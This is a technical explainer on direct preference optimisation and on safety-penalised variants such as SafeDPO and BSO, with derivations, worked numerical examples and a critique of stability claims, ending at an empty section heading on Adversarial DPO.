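# Adding an explicit safety penalty to direct preference optimisation

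## How direct preference optimisation works, and why safety training strains it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chat model on pairs of responses, where an annotator has judged one response in each pair better than the other. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a separate model to score responses. Developers also use DPO for safety training, which aims to make a model decline dangerous requests and still answer harmless ones. Several research groups have added a safety penalty to DPO, either by subtracting an amount from the reward of an unsafe response or by adding a loss term that lowers the response's probability. Some of them argue that the penalty also makes training more stable.

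### Supervised fine-tuning and preference data

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of that response, $\pi(y\mid x)$. A model treated as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy. The probability of any response of ordinary length is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, a negative number that is closer to zero for more likely responses.

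Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe the usual training sequence. Pre-training on a large body of text gives the model general command of language and broad knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions by raising the probability of demonstration responses to a set of prompts. For the last stage, preference training, developers collect two responses to each prompt, and a human or another language model marks the better one. The marked response is the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$ (for winner and loser). Before preference training begins, developers also freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model. They measure change against this copy, which is called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

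RLHF uses the pairs in two steps. It first fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ that gives chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. It then trains the policy on responses that the policy itself generates, so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by the coefficient beta. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards text that scores well because of errors in the reward model but reads badly to people.

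### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective and removes the reward model by algebra. The KL divergence is itself an average, taken over the policy's own responses, of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. For a single prompt, then, both terms fit under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

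Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the average becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on the second part. The first part is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward: at a beta of 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 2.7.

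This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every response the model could possibly produce and nobody can compute it. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Computing it for the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, requires only two log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference model.

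The next ingredient is an assumption about annotators. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that the formula, by convention, sets the noise in annotators' judgements to one unit. In general, DPO's beta is the weight on the KL divergence penalty divided by that noise.

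Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. What remains is the difference between two implicit rewards, called the reward margin. Let $g(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The implicit reward is then $\beta g(y)$, and the reward margin is

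$$m=\beta\left(g(y_w)-g(y_l)\right).$$

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the annotators' choices by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss, averaged over the preference data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right].$$

DPO removes the reward model and the need to generate responses during training. It also loses the KL penalty that RLHF applies to whatever the policy generates, because the DPO loss contains terms only for the two responses in each pair. The two approaches share an optimum in theory, but practical runs rarely reach it, and Cherednichenko and Klypa argue that the shape of the gradient therefore matters more than the stationary solution. They also describe DPO's substitute for the KL penalty as flawed, because it has different minimisers from the true divergence.

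### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Write $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and the rejected response. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\nabla_\theta\ell_w-\nabla_\theta\ell_l\right)\right].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each update pushes to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected response, in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor, called the gradient weight, is always between 0 and 1. It is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the model has already learned have less and less effect on training. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a cruder method, which lowers the probability of rejected responses without such a weight, led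 the model to produce meaningless text.

This example uses one preference pair and sets beta to 0.1, a common default. The policy starts out identical to the reference model and gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The table shows this starting point and two possible states after an update. The update is unrealistically large to keep the numbers readable.

| | Start | Update A | Update B |
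|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −40 | −38 | −45 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −38 | −48 | −55 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

At the start, the margin is zero and the weight is one half. This is true of every pair in every DPO run, and it holds here even though the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. After update A, the chosen response has gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one has lost 10. The margin is now $0.1\times 2-0.1\times(-10)=1.2$, and the pair's weight has fallen to less than half its starting value. If the update had gone the wrong way and produced a margin of −1.2, the weight would have risen to 0.77.

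Update B yields the same margin, weight and loss, but the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than it was at the start. The loss is just as low because the rejected response's probability has fallen by an even larger factor. The probability removed from both responses must have gone to other responses, and the loss for this pair does not determine which ones.

### Why preference data does not secure safety

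The derivation takes the annotators' preferences as given. If they prefer the more helpful answer, DPO raises its probability relative to the other answer, even when it helps with something harmful. Suppose a prompt asks how to enter a neighbour's house unnoticed, and one response lists workable methods while the other is vague. An annotator who judges helpfulness alone will pick the list. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *BSO* that the most helpful response to a dangerous prompt is often also the most unsafe. Some annotation guidelines explicitly separate helpfulness from safety. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) told their human evaluators that helpfulness leaves aside morality and personal safety.

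The same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on helpfulness preferences and scored its responses with an automatic model of harm. The harm model classified 36% of the responses as harmless, compared with 45.25% for the supervised model from which training had started, so preference training had made the model less safe. On the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, a benchmark that also includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, the DPO model gave a harmless response 14.5% of the time. A model trained with DPO on harmlessness preferences did so 81.5% of the time. Both runs used the same algorithm, and the large gap comes from what the annotators were comparing.

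Collecting preferences about safety does not remove the problem, because these are still comparisons, and the safer of two responses can be unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses in two widely used datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where they took "chosen" to mean the safer of the two responses, it classified 82.2% of chosen responses as unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, it classified 87.2% of rejected responses as safe, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to responses there often being rejected for being less helpful. These figures rest on a single AI judge and one particular safety policy, and a different policy would change them. But they would have to be very inaccurate to support the assumption that "chosen" means safe and "rejected" means unsafe.

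Using expert annotators does not remove the difficulty. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The model that the clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, second from the bottom in preference, failed in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same cases, so these rates cannot be used to rank them by safety. The individual votes are more telling, because surface features such as length and clarity accounted for slightly more of the variation in preference than the clinicians' own ratings of harm and accuracy did.

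Kim and colleagues also trained a version of DPO after discarding every pair whose preferred response was unsafe. Its share of harmless responses on the unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 14.5% to only 26.5%. Many of the remaining pairs may have carried little information about safety, since comparing two safe answers teaches the model nothing about refusing. But the loss itself may also be part of the explanation, and update B is relevant here. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) writes the DPO loss for a pair as a function of the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so adding or subtracting the same amount from both doesn't change the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that when no response appears in more than one pair, every global minimiser of the loss sends the ratio between chosen and rejected probabilities,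 measured against the reference model, to infinity for any positive beta. This ratio can grow without limit even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

The loss trains the model to make an unsafe rejected response less likely relative to its chosen partner, but it does not cap the unsafe response's actual probability. A safe chosen response, such as a refusal, can also become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch (one pass through the data) kept falling. The loss has no term for an unsafe response that appears in no pair.

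Better examples alone may not let DPO escape the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many training configurations for models that act through software tools and found that gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness ($R^2=0.77$). The training data contained responses that scored well on both counts, often by gathering information and then offering the user clear options instead of acting directly. Training for both goals at once still produced a result on the same trade-off line. This finding may not carry over from agents to ordinary chat.

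### Four meanings of "stable"

An explicit penalty is one response to these gaps, and its advocates sometimes say it also makes training more stable. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, report that their penalty gives "a more stable training procedure" than DPO. They suggest that the criteria behind "chosen" and "rejected" can be ambiguous, and that a separate criterion for toxic responses compensates for this. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, similarly credit DPO with more stable training than RLHF because it removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. In this literature, "stable" can refer to at least four different properties, and a method can have one without the others.

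The most visible kind of stability is smoothness, meaning that the loss and the log-probabilities change gradually, without spikes or divergence. A smooth loss curve is weak evidence of anything further, because the loss depends on beta and the difference in log-probabilities only through their product. A difference of 12 at a beta of 0.1 and a difference of 120 at a beta of 0.01 both give a loss of 0.26. Kruzhilov shows training runs whose loss curves nearly coincide while their KL divergence from the reference model differs several-fold. Someone monitoring a run therefore needs to plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately. A rising loss can also mislead. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared variants of DPO on grade-school mathematics problems, and the loss of one of them, SPPO, climbed to 84. Its models still averaged 52.60% correct,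 against 49.76% for plain DPO.

Stability can also mean low sensitivity to settings, above all to beta and the learning rate, which fixes the size of each update. The two interact in DPO because beta multiplies the whole gradient. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the difference in log-probabilities has size $\beta/2$, so cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first step ten times smaller under plain gradient descent. Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs per setting, and the measured gradients matched the prediction to within about 2%. Final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, but at still smaller values the policy hardly moved, contrary to the usual reading that a smaller beta lets it move further from the reference model. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, partly hide beta's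 effect on step size. A claim that a new term makes DPO less sensitive therefore needs a sweep over both settings, since a term that only rescales the gradient may do no more than a new learning rate would.

A third property is agreement across random seeds. The seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples, and a stable method gives similar results whichever seed is used. In the mathematics comparison just mentioned, plain DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 percentage points over five seeds, while a variant named ORPO had 0.60. ORPO also had the highest average, 4.12 points above DPO, but even that lead did not pass the study's corrected threshold for significance. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better. Kumar and colleagues report their safety results over three seeds. Kim and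 Lee trained only once, with seed 42, so their experiment cannot show whether their penalty makes results more consistent across seeds.

Finally, "stable" can mean that the model's responses do not become repetitive, incoherent or empty. Quality can decline gradually or collapse. Kumar and colleagues shortened one model's training from five epochs per stage to four because the fifth had slightly degraded its output. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained a Llama 3.1 model with DPO at a beta of 0.01, quality fell so far that the attack success rate, the share of malicious prompts that draw an unsafe response, was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. A model that cannot write a coherent paragraph cannot give usable instructions for a crime, so its failure may look like progress if it is tested only on a safety benchmark.

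## Deriving a preference loss from a reward with a safety penalty

The most direct way to put safety into DPO is to change the reward before deriving the loss. DPO's derivation works for any finite reward, so a penalty subtracted from the reward of unsafe responses becomes a term in the loss. Kim and colleagues make this penalty infinite in SafeDPO, while Nguyen and colleagues keep it finite in Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO). The two groups disagree about what the resulting term means but arrive at nearly the same training procedure.

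### The penalised objective and its optimal policy

Let $s(x,y)$ be the safety label of a response, which is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Subtracting a constant $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response turns the RLHF objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-C\,s(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The optimal policy has the same form as before, with the penalised reward in place of the original one:

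$$\pi^*_C(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{-C\,s(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The penalty divides the odds of any unsafe response against any safe one by $e^{C/\beta}$, so its strength depends on $\beta$ as well as $C$. A penalty of $C = 1$ divides the odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Suppose the prompt asks how to enter a neighbour's house unnoticed, and the model has only three possible responses. It can refuse, help safely by suggesting a call to the neighbour, or list workable methods. The rewards below measure only helpfulness, and beta is 1.

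| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal, $C=0$ | Optimal, $C=4$ | Optimal, $C=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Safe help | 0.30 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe help | 0.50 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0 |

With no penalty, the three responses have weights of 0.2, $0.3e\approx 0.82$ and $0.5e^2\approx 3.69$, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. Training on helpfulness alone raises the unsafe response's probability from 50% to 78%. A penalty of 4 reduces its weight to $0.5e^{-2}\approx 0.07$ and its probability to 6%.

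Safe help stays about four times as likely as refusal at every value of $C$, because the penalty applies to neither response. So the objective itself does not push the model to refuse where it could help safely, but wrong labels can. If an annotator marked the safe help as unsafe, an infinite penalty would leave refusal as the only permitted response.

If an unsafe response is helpful enough, its reward can still outweigh a finite penalty. If the unsafe response had a reward of 6 instead of 2, a penalty of 4 would put it back at 78%. This is the main argument for an infinite penalty.

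### From the policy to the loss

Let $\rho_C$ be the probability of the chosen response divided by that of the rejected one under the optimal policy, and let $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ be the same ratio under the reference model. The normalising sum cancels, which leaves

$$\rho_C=\rho_{\text{ref}}\;e^{(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta}\;e^{-C(s_w-s_l)/\beta}.$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the safety labels of the chosen and the rejected response. Taking logarithms, multiplying by beta and rearranging gives

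$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=m+C(s_w-s_l),$$

where $m$ is the reward margin, now computed for the optimal policy. The next step is what puts $C$ inside the loss. Nguyen and colleagues assume that annotators compared the responses for helpfulness only, so the Bradley–Terry model applies to $r$ and not to the penalised reward. Substituting the right-hand side into that model and fitting by maximum likelihood gives

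$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(m+C(s_w-s_l)\right)\right].$$

When both responses have the same safety label, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When a safe response beat an unsafe one, the term becomes $-C$, and the policy needs a reward margin larger by $C$, the safety margin, to reach the same loss. When an unsafe response beat a safe one, the term becomes $+C$, so the loss is close to zero from the start and the pair has little effect on training. With $C = 4$, these two kinds of pair begin with gradient weights of 0.98 and 0.02 respectively, whereas DPO would give both 0.5.

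The example shows that the loss recovers the right policy. Unsafe help has a helpfulness reward 1 higher than safe help, so 73% of annotators prefer it. The loss is lowest when the sigmoid reproduces that share. This happens when the reward margin in favour of safe help is 3, which is the penalty of 4 minus the helpfulness gap of 1. The reference odds of unsafe to safe help are $0.5/0.3\approx 1.67$, and multiplying them by $e^{-3}$ gives 0.083, which matches the table's ratio of 0.06 to 0.75 up to rounding.

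The calculation requires knowing that 73% of annotators prefer the unsafe response. A preference dataset typically records one verdict per pair, so the model has to estimate that share from similar pairs in the data.

### The dataset and its labels

Both groups train on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. According to Kim and colleagues, each entry contains a prompt, two responses, and labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer. Each response is also labelled safe or unsafe, so a pair can contain two safe responses, two unsafe ones, or one of each. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025) describes a larger collection of 166,800 preference records, some with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and others with a single judgement that trades one against the other.

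The derivation needs separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If annotators had already marked down an answer's helpfulness because it was dangerous, subtracting $C$ would penalise the same danger twice. Neither SafeDPO nor BSO uses the label that identifies the safer response, since the helpfulness comparison and the two safety labels are enough. The safety labels are yes-or-no, however, so a mildly offensive joke and instructions for a bomb incur the same penalty. Nguyen and colleagues list the yes-or-no labels as a limitation of their method, and note that the method inherits any errors in them.

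### SafeDPO: an infinite penalty and a rule for the data

Earlier work on safety in RLHF usually limited the average harm of a model's responses. In Safe RLHF, for example, developers train a separate cost model to score harm, and the policy must keep its expected cost below a threshold. A policy can satisfy such a limit and still give some unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues instead start from the hard constraint that the policy must give every unsafe response zero probability. They express this as a reward of minus infinity for unsafe responses, which corresponds to the last column of the first table.

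To connect the hard constraint to a finite penalty, they make two assumptions. On every prompt, the reference model must give safe responses a combined probability of at least some $\delta>0$, and the helpfulness reward must lie between fixed limits $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. They then prove that the optimal policy's unsafe share is at most $\epsilon$ whenever

$$C\;\geq\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

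In the example, $\delta$ is 0.5 and the rewards span 2, so the bound gives a $C$ of about 6.6 for an unsafe share of at most 1%. The actual share at that value is about 0.5%, so the bound is somewhat conservative. As $C$ grows, the optimal policy converges to the one that satisfies the hard constraint.

Kim and colleagues call the first assumption mild, because a refusal is always a possible response. That seems right for this purpose, since a language model normally gives every finite text some probability and $\delta$ enters the bound only through a logarithm. Lowering $\delta$ from one half to one in a thousand raises the required $C$ by 6.9 at a beta of 1, and by 0.69 at a beta of 0.1. But the bound applies to the exact optimum of the objective, and a trained model may be far from it.

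An infinite penalty also makes the data easier to handle. Every safe response now beats every unsafe one, whatever the annotators thought of their helpfulness, so the safety labels alone settle the order of a mixed pair. Kim and colleagues turn this into a rule for preparing the data:

- If the chosen response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
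- If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair.

They then apply the ordinary DPO loss to the remaining pairs. Their proof that this equals the loss under the infinite penalty treats each kind of pair separately, and it is straightforward when at least one response is safe. When both are unsafe, both rewards are minus infinity, so their difference is undefined and the Bradley–Terry model gives no probability. Kim and colleagues argue that such pairs lie outside the distribution of the preference data, but in their set-up the pairs come from the reference model, which can easily produce two unsafe responses. Dropping these pairs is better seen as a sensible convention than as a consequence of the derivation. Under any finite penalty, $C$ would cancel, and the pair would train the model to prefer the more helpful of two unsafe responses, which few developers would want.

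A drawback of this convention is that a prompt is dropped from training if the data contain only unsafe responses to it, so no update acts directly on those responses. How often this happens depends on who assigns the labels. With labels from the AI judge that Kumar and colleagues used, the convention would discard roughly four-fifths of the data.

After establishing the rule, Kim and colleagues add a safety margin $\Delta$ to the mixed pairs:

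$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(m-\Delta(s_l-s_w)\right)\right].$$

The average is over the prepared data, in which the unsafe response of a mixed pair is always the rejected one. They include the margin because reordering alone might suppress unsafe responses only gradually.

### When a preference is certain

On a mixed pair, the safe response is always the preferred one in the prepared data, so no finite reward margin $m$ minimises the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, which approaches zero only as $m$ goes to infinity.

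Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed this situation for DPO in general. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can produce the matching probability of 100% only if the difference in reward is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large the coefficient of the KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty's effective strength declines as preferences become more certain. They also ran a small simulation with three responses, in which the data ranked the responses consistently and contained each comparison once. At every KL coefficient they tried, DPO moved towards always giving the top-ranked response over 18,000 training steps.

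Ordinary DPO has this problem too, because a pair's preference looks certain when all its labels agree. If the true preference is 80%, three annotators will all choose the favoured response about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because its separate reward model never fits such data perfectly, which keeps the rewards finite.

Collecting more verdicts would help ordinary DPO, because disagreement among annotators restores a finite minimum. It would not help SafeDPO on mixed pairs, where the certainty comes from the objective rather than a shortage of data. The standard equivalence between DPO and RLHF does not cover this case, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove it by assuming that the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimiser, which they say is meant to exclude infinite rewards. SafeDPO's derivation is still meaningful as the limit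 of ever larger finite penalties, but it does not identify a minimum that training could reach.

The aim is to give unsafe responses zero probability, so for those responses it does not matter that the KL penalty fails to protect them. But every update towards that aim also changes parameters that the model uses for other prompts. The loss on a pair can also keep falling while the safe response becomes less likely, as in update B of the earlier example.

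Some evidence suggests that beta controls this drift poorly. Cherednichenko and Klypa varied beta on a Llama 3.1 model and found that it did not predictably limit how far SafeDPO moved from the reference model. They connect this result to the analysis by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They found the same for plain DPO, so the experiment does not show that the certainty of SafeDPO's preferences worsened the problem. Other causes are possible. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, also report severe overfitting in safety training, but they trace it to models comprehending one response in a pair better than the other.

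Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1. For a single pair, the resulting loss is proportional to

$$\left(g(y_w)-g(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $g$ is again the log-ratio of a response (its log-probability under the policy minus that under the reference model) and $\tau$ plays the role of beta. At a $\tau$ of 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 148, and any further increase raises the loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that the squared form discourages large departures from the reference model's log-ratios, a property that the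 minimiser of DPO's loss on a dataset lacks.

This control seems to limit safety gains. Cherednichenko and Klypa compared methods across eight families of base models and found that IPO resisted over-refusal and remained helpful, but its safety gains were marginal. They ran IPO, DPO and SafeDPO with the default settings from the original publications, so a smaller $\tau$ might have given IPO larger gains.

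### What the theorem about the margin amounts to

Kim and colleagues prove that SafeDPO has the same set of optimal policies for every $\Delta\geq 0$. On their poster, they add that the margin increases the separation between safe and unsafe responses "without changing the optimal policy". The separation is already infinite at the optimum, so the margin can only increase it in a model that has not reached the optimum.

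The theorem holds because adding a finite number to an infinite target does not change it. For the same reason, beta does not affect the optimum for mixed pairs. The theorem is therefore little reassurance about a model trained for three epochs, as Kim and colleagues' was.

In such a model, the margin $\Delta$ has a considerable effect. The gradient weight of a mixed pair is $\sigma(\Delta-m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. Kim and colleagues use $\Delta=10$ in their main comparison, so the weight starts at 0.99995 instead of 0.5. It falls to 0.5 only when $m$ reaches 10, and at their beta of 0.1 this means that the odds of the safe response over the unsafe one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. They say that $\Delta$ mainly affects the course of training, and warn that a very large value can damage the model's output. Anyone using SafeDPO should therefore test $\Delta$ as they would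 a learning rate, because the theorem does not guarantee that every value is harmless.

They also propose applying the data rule and the margin to other losses, including IPO, and say that the resulting methods have the same guarantees. This cannot be true for IPO, because its squared loss has its minimum at a finite reward margin, and subtracting $\Delta$ inside the square only moves that minimum by $\Delta$. The theorem depends on the loss having no minimum at a finite margin, which is the defect that IPO was designed to remove.

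### Whether the penalty counts twice

Nguyen and colleagues call SafeDPO's margin a heuristic, and the first SafeDPO preprint supports this description. In it, Kim and colleagues obtained their main objective by reordering preferences, then added the margin as an extra. Nguyen and colleagues derive a term of the same form from a finite penalty, and their algebra is sound. However, they are wrong to write that the result "is exactly the SafeDPO objective". The expression inside the logarithm is the same, but they average over the original helpfulness labels, while SafeDPO averages over the data after swapping and dropping, so the minimum is different.

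In their practical algorithm, Nguyen and colleagues also swap and drop pairs, and they keep $C$ in the loss. They explain that a very large $C$ makes training numerically unstable and that swapping achieves the same effect without the instability. They point out that a penalty larger than the gap in helpfulness reverses the order of a mixed pair. However, the reversed preference is still not certain. In the example, where the gap is 1, annotators who judged by the penalised reward would choose safe help 62% of the time with a penalty of 1.5 and 95% of the time with a penalty of 4. Swapping every such pair treats the probability as 100% in both cases.

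To show whether this counts the penalty twice, the table separates the labels from the constant in the loss. It covers the comparison between safe and unsafe help, with beta set to 1. The initial push is the average gradient weight at the start of training, where updates that favour safe help count as positive and those that favour unsafe help count as negative.

| How the pair is labelled | Share won by safe help | Constant in the loss | Initial push | Reward margin at the minimum |
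|---|---|---|---|---|
| By helpfulness | 27% | 0 | −0.23 | −1 |
| By helpfulness | 27% | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| By penalised reward, $C=4$ | 95% | 0 | 0.45 | 3 |
| By penalised reward, $C=4$ | 95% | 4 | 0.93 | 7 |
| By SafeDPO's rule | 100% | 0 | 0.50 | infinite |
| By SafeDPO's rule | 100% | 4 | 0.98 | infinite |

To apply a penalty of 4 correctly, one can either keep the helpfulness labels and put 4 in the loss, or collect labels that already reflect the penalty and leave the loss unchanged. Either way, the reward margin settles at 3. Doing both counts the penalty twice and gives a margin of 7, the same as a penalty of 8. Swapping the pairs and keeping the constant also counts the penalty twice, but because the target is infinite, the only visible effect is a stronger push during training. After the swap, $C$ no longer measures how much reward an unsafe response loses, and BSO's proof that a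 finite $C$ leads to a particular optimal policy no longer applies.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the swap matters far more than the constant. They added a margin of 10 to DPO on the original helpfulness labels, which amounts to Nguyen and colleagues' loss with $C = 10$. This raised the share of harmless responses from their 7-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to only 51.6% (measured with a different harm model from the one behind the 36% reported earlier). When they kept the margin but discarded every pair with an unsafe winner, the share was 62.1%. SafeDPO, trained with the same margin on the filtered data plus the swapped pairs, reached 97.2%.

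The loss with the better derivation thus fell far short of its theoretical optimum, at which unsafe responses would have almost vanished. One likely reason is that, with $C$ at 10, a pair with an unsafe winner and a safe loser starts with a gradient weight of about 0.00005, so it has almost no effect on the model, while a swapped pair lowers the probability of the unsafe response. Another is that the original data retain the pairs with two unsafe responses, and training on these still favours the more helpful of the two. Data preparation deserves attention before the choice of constant when adding a safety term to DPO.

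### BSO's family of losses

The loss derived above is one of many with the same optimum. Nguyen and colleagues define a ratio for each pair,

$$R=\exp\left(-m-C(s_w-s_l)\right),$$

and show that the policy is optimal when $R$ equals the odds with which annotators prefer the rejected response to the chosen one. If this holds for every pair, all the ratios between response probabilities are correct. The probabilities themselves then follow, because they must add up to one.

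The remaining choice is how to measure the mismatch between $R$ and its target. Nguyen and colleagues use Bregman divergences, a class of measures built from a convex function $h$. Each one is the gap between $h$ at the target and the line that touches $h$ at the current value. Nobody knows the target odds for a given pair, but when the average runs over annotators' choices, the unknown term can be rewritten using the same comparisons with the two responses exchanged. The loss for a pair becomes

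$$h'(R)\,R-h(R)-h'(1/R).$$

With a logistic $h$, this reduces to $\log(1+R)$, the loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ above. Other choices of $h$ lead to the same optimal policy in theory, provided the model is flexible enough and the data cover every possible pair, but they weight the pairs differently during training.

With the logistic choice, the gradient weight is $R/(1+R)$ and never exceeds 1. Nguyen and colleagues want pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser to count for more, so they prefer a function with the weight

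$$\frac{R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda}}{4}.$$

This weight equals 0.5 when $R$ is 1, as in DPO, and grows without limit as $R$ increases. In their main experiments $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $C$ is 30. If their code follows the published formula, a mixed pair starts with $R=e^{30}$ and a weight of about $10^{15}$. They cap the size of the gradient, which keeps such a step from ruining the model, but one mixed pair would still determine almost the entire direction of any update that included it.

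The weight also grows as $R$ approaches zero, which happens on pairs the model has already learned. DPO gradually stops training on such pairs, but this loss trains on them harder. The loss falls towards minus infinity instead of levelling off at zero when the safe response always wins, as it does after swapping. This worsens the weakness that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found in DPO. Nguyen and colleagues report a better balance of safety and helpfulness than SafeDPO on two models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. In their tests on the smaller model, safety and helpfulness both fell sharply once $\lambda$ reached 0.6.

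## Adversarial DPO: penalising a toxic response the model generates itself

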